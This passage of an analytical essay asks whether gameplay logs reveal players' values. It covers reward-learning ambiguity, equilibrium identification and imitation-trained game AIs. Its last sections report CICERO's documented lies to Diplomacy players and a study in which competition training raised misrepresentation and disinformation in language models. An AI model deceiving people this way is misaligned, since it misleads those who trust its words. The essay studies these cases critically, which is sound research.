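In Formosa and colleagues' small-group interviews with 25 players, those who had seen sensible labels were more inclined to treat the meter as a moral guide, while those who had seen reversed labels were more inclined to treat it as a score and react without much reflection. Competitive games have scores of the second kind, which nobody mistakes for moral advice. A chess player, for example, doesn't think taking a queen is virtuous just because it helps to win.

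The preference for good conduct also appears in commercial data, though less strongly. Formosa and colleagues cite figures from the game *Mass Effect 3*, in which 64.5% of players took the "paragon" path and 35.5% the ruthless "renegade" one. They also cite research suggesting that most people choose the good path at least the first time they play. If so, the same person's log could show kind choices in the first playthrough and cruel ones in a later one, because the player wanted to see the rest of the story.

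### Why competitive games may be different

Players of story games have no opponent. In Diplomacy, Russia might reasonably have feared that Turkey would attack first, and could have lost the game by keeping a promise. Nobody will exploit Frankie for leaving the dog alone. A story game can therefore show what players choose when they have nothing to fear from another person, which a competitive log rarely does.

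Kindness also requires little sacrifice in most of these stories. A player who declines to rob the sleeping man loses a little imaginary money, and the plot goes on. In a ranked match, sparing an opponent may mean losing, and in a team game, teammates may lose too. A person who is gentle in a story and merciless in a ranked match could easily have the same values in both.

The time players have to choose may also matter. *The Great Fire* had no time limit, and its designers made sure players could rely on the stated consequences of each option. A person playing a shooting game has a fraction of a second to act and often doesn't know what the other player will do. Reflection is part of what makes something a value rather than a passing impulse, so slow choices should be better evidence of what players value. But they also give people time to consider how they will look, especially in front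 of a researcher.

The studies can't separate these explanations, because story games usually differ from competitive ones in all these ways at once. Choices in story games are also hard to interpret because they have no real victim. A competitive player who cheats an ally of a victory disappoints a real person, even if that person agreed to the rules. The dog in *The Great Fire* feels nothing, so players who spare it may be expressing concern for animals, protecting their self-image or just playing Frankie as a decent character.

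The online game *ArcheAge* provided a rare case in which the opponents were real but the usual rewards and penalties became pointless. Many players share its world, where they complete quests, develop their characters and can kill other players' characters. Before its release, the company ran a trial version whose players knew that everything in it would be deleted on a certain date. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (2017), Kang, Blackburn and colleagues analyzed 270 million records of these players' actions.

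As the end approached, players largely stopped working on their characters, completing far fewer quests and gaining fewer levels. We would expect this if progress had been a goal they could easily give up. A small number of players became more likely to kill others, but most did not, even though their characters had almost nothing left to lose.

Fear of losing progress probably wasn't the main thing that kept most of these players from killing. Their restraint might have come from concern for other players, habit, a lack of interest in fighting, or the expectation of meeting the same people again after the game's release. The records from the trial's last days leave out players who had already quit, and those players may have cared least about the others. The records also cover only the game, so they don't show whether the few who turned to killing treated people any worse outside it.

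## What can reward learning recover from competitive play?

Reward learning searches for the goals that would explain a player's moves. Many different rewards explain the same moves equally well, even when the player has no opponent, so even a large number of moves may not reveal the right goals.

### One player, many rewards

If a solitaire player always makes the move most likely to win, a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing explains their choices, but so does 100 and 0, or 6 and 5. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this ambiguity as harmless because all these rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. It is less harmless that a reward of zero for everything also fits. A player who doesn't care what happens has no reason to avoid any move, including the ones in the log.

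Other rewards add feelings that cancel out over a game. Suppose a chess player gets a thrill worth 9 from going a queen ahead, and loses the same amount when the advantage disappears or the game ends. The gains and losses sum to zero over the game, so this player makes the same moves as someone who cares only about the result. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) explain in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that an analyst can't rule out such additions even by knowing exactly how often the player makes each move.

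An analyst can often narrow down what a player values by watching the same player under different rules. This doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, which is that different combinations of values and decision-making can explain the same behavior.

### When the player might be making mistakes

So far we have assumed that the player is good at getting what they want. But a chess player who leaves a queen undefended may want to win and have missed the threat, or may be losing to a small child on purpose.

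Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into conduct, including all the person's biases and blunders. If *p* is the planner and *R* the reward, then the person's policy is

π = *p*(*R*)

An analyst observes a player's policy π and wants to infer the player's reward *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. One such planner always produces π, whatever the reward is. So even perfect knowledge of how someone plays can't rule out any reward unless the analyst assumes something about the planner.

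Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three absurd explanations whose programs are about as short as possible.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the player did, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the player took, 0 for the others |
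| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the player took, 0 for the others |

These three explanations are short because they add only a line or two of code to the player's policy, and every full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce that policy.

A sensible explanation of behavior probably needs a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic model of the planner would have to include how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

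The argument about reversed rewards is stronger because it works however complex the sensible explanation is. If we negate the reward in that explanation and assume the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, we get a second explanation that is almost the same length and predicts the same moves in every game. For example, a chess player who wants to win and is fairly good at it could also be described as one who wants to lose but makes the same moves because they plan against their own goal. We therefore can't choose between the two explanations by favoring the simpler one or by collecting more data.

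Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that nobody can get these from observation alone. This supports the weak thesis, that logs alone are not enough. But it applies equally to a complete record of someone's life, so it is no special reason to distrust game logs. It doesn't support the strong thesis, which is about methods that may use outside assumptions.

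### Alice's last hand

Agents who are perfectly bad at everything sound far-fetched, so Armstrong also used a more ordinary example from Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can only call or fold.

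Alice might reason that Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards, or she might infer from his confident betting that he has them. Her aim is also uncertain. She may want the money, or she may hope to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive if he wins.

| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice wants money** | Call | Fold |
| **Alice wants to please Bob** | Fold | Call |

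If she wants to please Bob and thinks she has the better hand, she folds to let him take the pot. If she thinks his hand is better, she calls so he wins more from her. Each action therefore fits both motives and both beliefs, and rules out only certain combinations of motive and belief.

Suppose an observer is 80% sure that Alice wants money and, separately, 50% sure that she thinks her hand is better. After she calls, the observer should still be 80% sure that she wants money. If the observer had been 90% sure that she thinks her hand is better, the call would raise that 80% to 97%. The observer can learn about her motive from the call only to the extent that they already know what she believes about her hand.

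Armstrong first argued that more data might not settle what Alice wanted. Even if she played aggressively all evening, she may have wanted Bob to savor a final victory over a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help much either, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction.

In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong conceded most of the objection. We could learn a lot from how Alice responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards, but we would be relying on assumptions about human behavior. In theory, an agent who wants Bob could act in every situation just like an Alice who wants money. We dismiss this possibility because no human we know is like that. Since people make similar assumptions about one another, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

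A reader replied that people's assumptions are no easier to identify than their values. Armstrong agreed, but thought both could be identified by examining how people represent a situation in their minds and which outcomes they label as better. That may be right, but it requires evidence about what happens in people's heads, which a log of actions doesn't contain.

The objection seems largely correct for ordinary poker players. If Alice folded strong hands only to Bob over a thousand hands, we could reasonably suspect that she was fond of him. However, most of the evidence Armstrong lists, such as the flirting and the talk with friends, comes from outside the poker log.

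### What an opponent adds

Alice's choice was hard to interpret even though Bob had no decisions left. When both players are still choosing, what a player wants may have no effect on their own moves.

Suppose that Row and Column each choose Left or Right at the same time. Row wants to match, and prefers matching on Left. Column wants to avoid a match. These are their payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
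|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Left** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

As with penalty kicks, both players have to mix their moves in equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoff is 2*q* from Left and 1 − *q* from Right. Row will mix only if these are equal, so *q* = 1/3. Likewise, Column will mix only if Row plays Left half the time.

If Row's payoff for matching on Left rises from 2 to 10, Row is indifferent when 10*q* = 1 − *q*, so Column now plays Left only 1/11 of the time. Row still plays Left half the time, because Column's payoffs haven't changed and that mix still keeps Column indifferent. The log of Row's moves therefore looks the same, even though Row wants one outcome five times as much as before. Similarly, Ann's dislike of bluffing changed how often Bob called but not how often she bluffed.

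An analyst who also has Column's log can learn more about Row's payoffs. Since Row must be indifferent between Left and Right, Row's payoff for matching on Left must be (1 − *q*)/*q* times the payoff for matching on Right. This ratio is 2 in the first game and 10 in the second. But the calculation works only if Column knows what Row wants and responds exactly as the theory requires. Any mistake Column makes about Row's payoffs will carry over into the analyst's estimate.

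The calculation also assumes that Row wants to match. Suppose Row hates matching, with payoffs of −2 for both playing Left, −1 for both playing Right and 0 otherwise. Against a Column who plays Left a third of the time, each of Row's moves earns −2/3 on average. Row is indifferent again, Column is still indifferent, and the original frequencies are an equilibrium of this game too. So both players' logs fit a Row who wants to match and a Row who wants to avoid matching, even though neither Row is making mistakes. Two people who both wanted to avoid a match would probably find a way to do so, for example with one always playing Left and the other always playing Right, but relying on this adds an assumption about which of several equilibria people will reach.

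### The set of rewards that fit

Because so many rewards can fit the same play, some researchers try to describe the whole set rather than pick one. The set always includes some useless members. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that a payoff matrix full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which rewards are consistent with observed play in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. In one version of their example, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the log shows both always hunting stag. If this is an equilibrium, the log implies only that neither hunter would do better by switching to hare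 alone. A hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything.

One reward that fits gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they choose differently and −1 if both hunt hare. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. In the real game, two hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare will both hunt hare, and neither can do better by switching alone. An analyst who used the fitted payoffs would wrongly rule this out. The log of Adam and Eve's games had a similar gap.

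A longer log may not help. Barbara and colleagues show that in some games, no finite amount of data is enough to reliably estimate the set of payoffs that fit the players' behavior. Suppose a chess player is in exact equilibrium. An opening they never use may be far worse than the ones they do use, but an opening they use even once in a billion games must be just as good as the others they use, because otherwise they would never play it. An analyst can't reliably tell from a log whether the player uses an opening never or once in a billion games. The problem becomes manageable if the analyst knows that players use each of their moves with at least some minimum frequency, or if the players are only approximately in equilibrium. So the difficulty comes from assuming that people play a perfect equilibrium, which they don't.

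### Why mistakes help

Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001) reports experiments in which people played various games once. In a matching game with symmetric payoffs, people played much as the theory predicts. When one prize was much larger than the others, the player who could win it chose the move leading to it far more often than equilibrium predicts. Jack Ochs had already found a similar effect in games that people played for 50 rounds. A human Row would therefore probably play Left more often once the prize rose to 10, and Row's own log would show the change after all.

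Game theorists often describe such behavior with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose better moves but sometimes choose worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of a move *a* is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(η × *u*(*a*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the average payoff from move *a*, given how often the opponent makes each of their moves, and η measures how carefully the player chooses. The player chooses at random when η is 0 and almost always picks the best move when η is very large.

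With η = 1 for both players, Row plays Left 59% of the time when the prize is 2 and 91% of the time when it is 10. Column plays Left 46% of the time when the prize is 2 and 30% when it is 10. Row's imperfect play therefore shows what Row wants in a way that perfect play did not.

To work backward from a log, an analyst compares how often the player makes two moves:

ln[P(*a*) / P(*b*)] = η × [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]

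If Row plays Left 91% of the time and η is 1, Left must be worth about 2.35 more to Row than Right on average. This difference could come from a prize of 10 for matching on Left, if Column plays Left 30% of the time. It could also come from a liking for Left, perhaps out of habit or superstition, that is worth 2.35 to Row whatever Column does. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm whose profit depends heavily on whether a rival is present can look identical to one whose profit doesn't, because only an average over the rival's actions can be recovered from the data.

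People's attitudes to risk add another unknown. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that a model with both noisy choice and risk aversion fitted the results of many matching pennies experiments very well. So a player who goes for a large prize less often than expected may value it less, or may just dislike gambling.

### When the equations have one solution

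An analyst can recover the payoffs uniquely in some competitive games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both players choose noisily as in the formula above.

If one player has *m* moves and the other has *n*, the game has *m* × *n* payoffs. The players' frequencies provide only *m* + *n* − 2 equations, because each move can only be compared with the same player's other moves. Rock-paper-scissors has 9 payoffs and 4 equations, and a game with ten moves per player has 100 payoffs and 18 equations.

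To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of features that the analyst already knows:

*Q*(*a*, *b*) = θ₁φ₁(*a*, *b*) + … + θ_dφ_d(*a*, *b*)

Under the linearity assumption, the payoff when the players choose *a* and *b* is a weighted sum of features φ, which might be the territory gained or the pieces lost. The analyst wants to learn the weights θ. Liao and colleagues prove that the log determines all *d* weights uniquely if and only if *d* of the equations it yields are independent of one another. This rank condition can't hold if there are more weights than equations, and it may fail even when there are enough equations.

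In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins a prize from the other if the coins match. The unknown weights are the prize for matching on heads and the prize for matching on tails. There are two equations, and they determine both prizes if the prizes differ. If the prizes are equal, both players show heads half the time, however large the prizes are. Both equations then reduce to the fact that the prizes are equal, so their size can't be recovered from the log.

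When the rank condition fails, infinitely many choices of weights fit. Liao and colleagues then estimate the set of all weights that fit, within a limit on their size. Their method also requires the analyst to know η. Doubling every payoff and halving η leaves the frequencies the same, so a player who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can leave the same log as one who cares less but chooses more carefully. This is a milder form of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between what people want and how well they pursue it.

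Freihaut and Ramponi consider a different assumption, that a player's reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the player's own move and a part that depends only on the opponent's. In a zero-sum game with noisy play, this determines the rewards up to a constant. But in a single-round game, it also means that a player's best move never depends on what the opponent does. That would make it an odd assumption about competitive play, since it rules out games like matching pennies and penalty kicks.

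An analyst might not need the exact reward to predict how someone will respond to a new situation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this easier task using the example of rangers and poachers. If the rangers always patrol the same way, the poachers' behavior shows what they prefer under that patrol, but perhaps not how they would react to another. Exact recovery is impossible when the poachers have no more moves than there are unknown weights. Even the easier task can fail. The paper proves that in some games, no method that watches one fixed pair of strategies can guarantee a nearly optimal patrol with better than even odds, even with unlimited data. Its solution is for the rangers to vary their patrols deliberately. Someone with a stored game log can't do this, and can only hope that the players happened to face opponents who behaved differently.

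Liu and Lin show that such accidental variation may technically be enough but still be of little use. If a player's opponents choose a certain move 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time, the equations may have a unique solution, but a tiny error in the frequencies will produce a large error in the payoffs. Liu and Lin studied American Airlines' decisions on routes where Southwest also appeared in the data. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so there was little information about what American did without it. Even the best-measured of Southwest's possible effects on American's payoffs had a range of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behavior. By their calculation, narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Ranked games may have a similar problem, because matchmaking pairs people with opponents of about the same strength,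 who may play similarly.

### The score and the player's own concerns

Suppose that all these conditions hold, and an analyst recovers a player's reward exactly. That reward still combines what the player wants because of the score with everything else the player cares about during the game. In the simplest case,

*R* = *w* × score + *c*

where *w* is how much the player wants a point and *c* covers other concerns, such as guilt, friendship or boredom.

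An analyst of Diplomacy logs might learn that the person playing Russia values stabbing an ally at 3 more than staying loyal, and that the stab gains 5 points. If the player values each point at 1, the remaining −2 must be a dislike of betrayal. If the player values each point at 2, the dislike is much stronger, at −7. If each point is worth only 0.6, the player has no dislike of betrayal at all. The 3 comes from the log and the 5 from the rulebook, but neither source gives *w*, the value of a point to the player. Comparing betrayals that gain different numbers of points could help, as long as the player's dislike of betrayal stays the same.

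Even the right *w* wouldn't show whether someone is a striving player or an achievement player. The −2 could also reflect either conscience or worry about what the other players will say afterwards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use a more specific version of the sum, in which the other concern is how well the other players do. For two players, the first player's effective reward is

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + λ*r*₂

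where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are what each player wants for themselves. The weight λ is positive for someone who wishes the other player well, zero for someone indifferent and negative for someone spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an analyst can separate the two parts in many games by watching the same people in several different groups.

This is harder when the players are competing directly for points and care about nothing else. If one player's gain in points is always the other's loss, then *r*₂ = −*r*₁, and the effective reward becomes

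*R*₁ = (1 − λ)*r*₁

In competitive play, concern for the opponent only reduces how much the player wants to win. Under the formula for noisy play, the log determines η × (1 − λ) but not η or λ separately, so we can't use it to tell kindness from carelessness. A considerate player with λ = ½ and η = 2 will choose each move with the same probability as an indifferent player with λ = 0 and η = 1, or a spiteful player with λ = −1 and η = ½. Changing opponents doesn't help if the player is equally considerate toward all of them. But if a player makes far more mistakes against a friend than against strangers of the same strength, the difference could be evidence of kindness.

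Assuming a game is zero-sum is convenient because both players' moves then give equations for the same payoffs. But in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, a game is zero-sum when every player's λ is −1, meaning each wants the others' loss as much as their own gain. They point out that people rarely feel this way, and that even a chess player may deliberately hold back. An analyst who assumes a zero-sum game is therefore assuming how the players feel about each other before looking at the log.

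## What do AI systems trained on player data learn?

Most developers who train AI on gameplay use imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what a player would do next. They don't try to infer what players want, so they avoid the problem that many different rewards can explain the same play.

### What imitation fits

An imitation model learns how often players took each action, given what was on the screen. If two-thirds of the players in some situation attacked and a third ran away, the best-fitting model attacks two-thirds of the time, whatever the attackers' motives were.

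A model trained to imitate player data learns to act as the players did in situations like those in the log. If a situation never came up, the log has no examples to imitate, so the model's behavior there depends on how it generalizes. A model that bluffs well in poker has learned which bets tend to go with which cards, but that training doesn't determine how it would answer a customer who asks whether a car's brakes work.

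A model trained to imitate players might also learn to represent their goals. If a chess player gives away two pieces for nothing, suspecting that the player is losing on purpose would help anyone predict the next move. The same guess could improve the predictions of a model given enough of the game. But these would be goals during play, and the model would use them to predict whichever player it was imitating.

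Some game-playing models receive too little information to account for what happened earlier in a game. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from NVIDIA and several universities that chooses its next 16 actions from a single image of the game. The researchers tried adding earlier images and found no benefit. A single image usually can't show that the player promised not to attack someone, or that an opponent let the player go a minute earlier.

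An imitator can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example in which drivers brake for obstacles and a brake light comes on when they do. Because braking lasts more than an instant, the light is on during most of it. A model may therefore learn to brake when it sees the light, which predicts the log well but makes for bad driving. Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data depended more on what was on the screen and less on copying their own previous actions, so this fault, at least, seems to shrink with scale.

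Their model, Pixels2Play, also shows the difference between copying players and pursuing their goals. In one maze in the shooting game *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and the model often failed to press all three. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button differs only subtly from what the experts did, so the model doesn't learn that it matters. The buttons would matter most to someone who wanted to get through the door. When the researchers added the instruction "press the red button", models of every size succeeded much more often.

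In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) trained a small model on 475 hours of *Quake* recordings from the same dataset. In 40 two-minute attempts at the first level, the model always got through the opening area and killed at least one enemy in 38 attempts, but it never finished the level. Malyshau attributes this to small errors that led the model into situations that were rare or absent in the recordings. Released versions of Pixels2Play and NitroGen also failed in all five of their attempts. That comparison is rough, especially for NitroGen, whose gamepad output Malyshau had to convert to keyboard controls.

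### What the tests measure

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built another system that plays many games and described it in *Game-TARS* (2025). Some newer systems depend much less on human players. The system in *Player-1* (2026) starts from about 6,000 recordings and then practices in artificial environments. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) introduced Script2Play, which learns to play from synthetic demonstrations.

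| System | Gameplay data | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours | Tasks in *Minecraft*, shooting games and unfamiliar web games |
| Pixels2Play | Over 8,300 hours from experienced players | Scores in two simple games, mistakes in four others, following instructions |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of online video from over 1,000 games | Success at 30 tasks in 10 games, learning a new game |
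| Player-1 | 6,044 recordings, then 16 synthetic environments | Success in games left out of training |
| Script2Play | 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations | Three sets of game tasks |

These tests measure how well a model plays, and none of them measures values. NitroGen's tasks include beating a boss and reaching a particular place, and human evaluators decide whether the model succeeded. A newer benchmark, *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), measures how well a model plays over shorter and longer stretches.

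NitroGen's developers also tested whether its training carries over to a new game. They trained the model on all the games but one, then gave it a limited amount of play from the remaining game. It completed 10% more tasks on average than a model trained only on that game, and up to 52% more on some kinds of task when data was scarce. Skill transferred between games, but a model can learn to dodge in one game and use that in another without learning anything about why people play either.

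A model can look human without having learned what players value, and tests of human likeness may not detect the difference. For Pixels2Play, evaluators watched videos and counted how often the model hit walls, shot into the air, missed targets, stood idle, shook the camera or did something that didn't look human, such as running in loops. A model that accurately shot its own teammates might well do fine on these counts.

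ByteDance's researchers made the most serious attempt to record what players were thinking. They required players to say their thoughts aloud at three or more key moments a minute, because reconstructing those thoughts afterwards is "nearly impossible". Yue and colleagues did try to reconstruct them, by having a commercial AI model watch the recordings and suggest instructions that could have guided the player, but they acknowledge that more than one answer can fit the same recording. Spoken thoughts are better evidence of why a player made a move. But a player who says "I need wood for a pickaxe" has explained a goal within *Minecraft*, and may be playing only because a researcher asked them to.

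General Intuition has a much larger supply of data from its sister company, Medal, which lets people save and share short clips of their games. According to Mobilegamer.biz, Medal has more than 17 million active players a month and is on track for 3 billion clips a year. Investors valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion in September 2026, up from $2.3 billion earlier in the year. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for the data.

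General Intuition wants this data to teach AI systems, such as those in robots and self-driving cars, how to move through space. Medal explains that players constantly make the kind of split-second decisions a driving system needs, such as dodging a crash. It records them as descriptions like "player moved forward" or "goal was scored", and leaves out raw key presses for privacy. Whether a player is kind hardly matters when the data is used to teach a robot to avoid obstacles such as chairs.

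### Who plays, and which moments survive

A model imitates only the play that reaches its training data. In the notation used for imitation learning, *a* is an action and *s* a situation. If "kept" means that a moment ended up in the data, the model fits

P(*a* | *s*, kept) ∝ P(*a* | *s*) × P(kept | *s*, *a*)

The first term on the right is how often players took the action. The second is how likely a moment was to be kept in the data, given what the player did.

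Suppose half of the Diplomacy players in some position stab an ally, and those who stab win 30% of the time, while those who stay loyal win 10%. A developer who keeps only the winners' records will have three stabs for every act of loyalty. A model trained to imitate those records will stab 75% of the time, although only half of the players did.

All of these developers select their data, though none quite so bluntly. NitroGen's data comes from videos in which an on-screen picture of the controller shows which buttons the player is pressing. The main early users of the software that displays this picture were speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, though many casual players now use it too. The original 71,000 hours came from 818 people who like to broadcast their play, an average of about 87 hours each.

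Magne and colleagues then removed stretches in which the player was using the controls less than half the time, because a model trained on everything did nothing too often. This removed 45% of the data. The filter suits the aim of producing an active player, but it makes the data less likely to include moments when someone stops to admire a view or hesitates before attacking. ByteDance's researchers object to removing all inaction, since a player sometimes has to wait. They found that over 90% of actions continue the previous one, so they instead halve an action's weight with each repetition.

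In Pixels2Play, experienced players record only active play. An automatic check flags any recording to which a small imitation model assigns low probability, and a person then reviews it. The check is meant to catch faulty recordings, but it could also flag a recording of a player who walks through a shooting game refusing to shoot, and the reviewer would then decide whether to keep it.

*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, reports that the players included paid annotators whom the company asked to play specific games. The annotators' logs therefore don't show which games they would choose to come back to, which is one of the better clues to a person's lasting interests.

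By contrast, players select Medal's clips themselves. The World Economic Forum's *General Intuition*, a company profile, calls each clip an "action-packed highlight". Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, notes to an interview with the company's CEO, Pim de Witte, describes the data as "peak human gameplay". Players who opt out also remove all their past clips from the data.

People enjoy sharing clips of disasters as well as victories. General Intuition also uses simulated driving, where de Witte says it sees more accidents in a day than happen in the whole United States (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). But anyone who used clips to estimate how often players show mercy, get bored or apologize would probably be far off.

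Players' choices of which clips to save provide some evidence of what they value. A player saves a clip after the moment has passed, when doing so can't improve the score. If someone plays 200 matches and saves only the three in which a friend did something ridiculous, we learn something about that player that we couldn't learn from the matches alone. Medal plans to learn from these choices to save clips automatically. We would learn more about what people care about from a model that predicts which moments they keep than from one that predicts how they move, though the predictions still wouldn't separate what they treasure from what they think their friends will like.

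### Alignment as playing like people

Researchers at Microsoft have tried to define what it would mean for an AI player to be aligned with human players. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, studied *Bleeding Edge*, an online game where two teams of four fight over power cells. They trained a model to imitate about 7,900 hours of play, then compared it with people on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or heading straight for an objective, and playing alone or with allies.

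For each scale, the researchers found moments when a player could have done either thing and measured how often the player did each. They define an AI as aligned if its behavior is spread along these scales the way people's is.

All 123 people who had played at least three games as a character called Daemon fled more than they fought, but some were much bolder than others, whereas this AI almost always fled. People playing Daemon spent about 56% of their time cooperating with allies, while the AI spent about 70% of its time alone.

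Some of the difference may be due to the set-up. The researchers compared 123 people with 116 runs of one model, and each run lasted only a minute. The model also saw 128 images at a time. If those were consecutive frames, they covered about two seconds, which is too short to tell whether the person being imitated is bold or timid. Sharma and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept and stopped training before it had gone through all the data once.

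A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the definition is about style. If players of a game bully beginners, an AI that did so equally often would count as aligned. This standard is reasonable for a company that wants lifelike opponents, but it treats what players do as the target, so it can't detect a difference between what they do and what they value.

Human players' scores didn't explain the differences in their styles, so the game's rewards evidently allowed people to play in their own way. This counts against the idea that game logs reflect only the score.

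But a player's style wasn't necessarily stable even within this one game. Sharma and colleagues looked at 23 people who had played several games as both Daemon and another character, ZeroCool. Of the 16 who were relatively inclined to flee as Daemon, nine (56%) were also inclined to flee as ZeroCool. Of the seven who were inclined to fight as Daemon, four (57%) were inclined to flee as ZeroCool. So knowing how someone played one character didn't help predict how they would play the other, though a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed with so few people. Still, it would be rash to call someone timid based on a log from one character.

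### CICERO and the honest diplomat

In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an AI that learned to play Diplomacy from human games, including the players' messages. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice its human opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers had records of about 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversation, for a total of nearly 13 million messages. They trained a language model to imitate the messages. A separate planning system predicted what the other players would do and chose moves that would work well against them.

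Lying was an obvious problem with this data. In the Diplomacy game described earlier, Russia's false offer of an alliance looked just like a sincere one. A model that only imitated such messages would learn to write promises of support when players do, whether or not its moves would provide that support.

The researchers therefore had a program label each message in the training data with the moves it seemed to refer to, so that the language model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. During a game, they gave the model the moves CICERO intended at that point. They described the resulting system as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

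Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2023 survey of AI deception. In one example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

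These failures probably have different causes. Matching a message to the current plan doesn't ensure that a promise is kept, because the planner can choose other moves on the next turn. A method that compares messages with moves also can't catch lies about matters off the board, like the phone call. People write such things in online games, and the model was imitating people.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, people played about two dozen games with CICERO. It consistently outplayed them, mainly through strategy, but was limited at both deception and persuasion. The critics' examples therefore don't establish that CICERO won by being a skilled liar.

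A model trained on CICERO's data could learn which promises people broke, since the logs contain both the messages and the moves that followed. But it couldn't learn which promises people had meant to break, because a player who sincerely offers support and then changes plans leaves the same record as one who was lying all along. The University of Maryland's labels distinguish the two, but they cover only 12 games. CICERO also played only Diplomacy, so its record can't show whether a model that learned to deceive there would deceive elsewhere.

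### Does competitive conduct spread?

The best evidence is indirect, because it comes from language models that weren't trained on player logs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Another model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who read two versions of each text and chose one.

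In one form of training, El and Zou kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to make that version more probable. Imitation learning has the same objective, except that here the model copies its own winning attempts, which makes this fairly similar to training on winners' game logs. In the other form, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

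El and Zou then used a third AI model to look for harmful content. It had increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version.

| Model and type of false content | Before training | Trained on winning texts | Also trained on audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
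| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama, disinformation in social media posts | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

This happened even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and dishonesty and success didn't always rise together. Training on winning texts raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches by more than half, yet its pitches beat the original model's only 50.08% of the time. Llama's posts became more popular and less false. Training on competition can apparently make a model more misleading, but the effect depends on what the audience likes.

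El and Zou tested their models on new products, candidates and news stories, but always on the same kind of task as in training. They didn't check whether a model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches also became less honest when giving medical advice.

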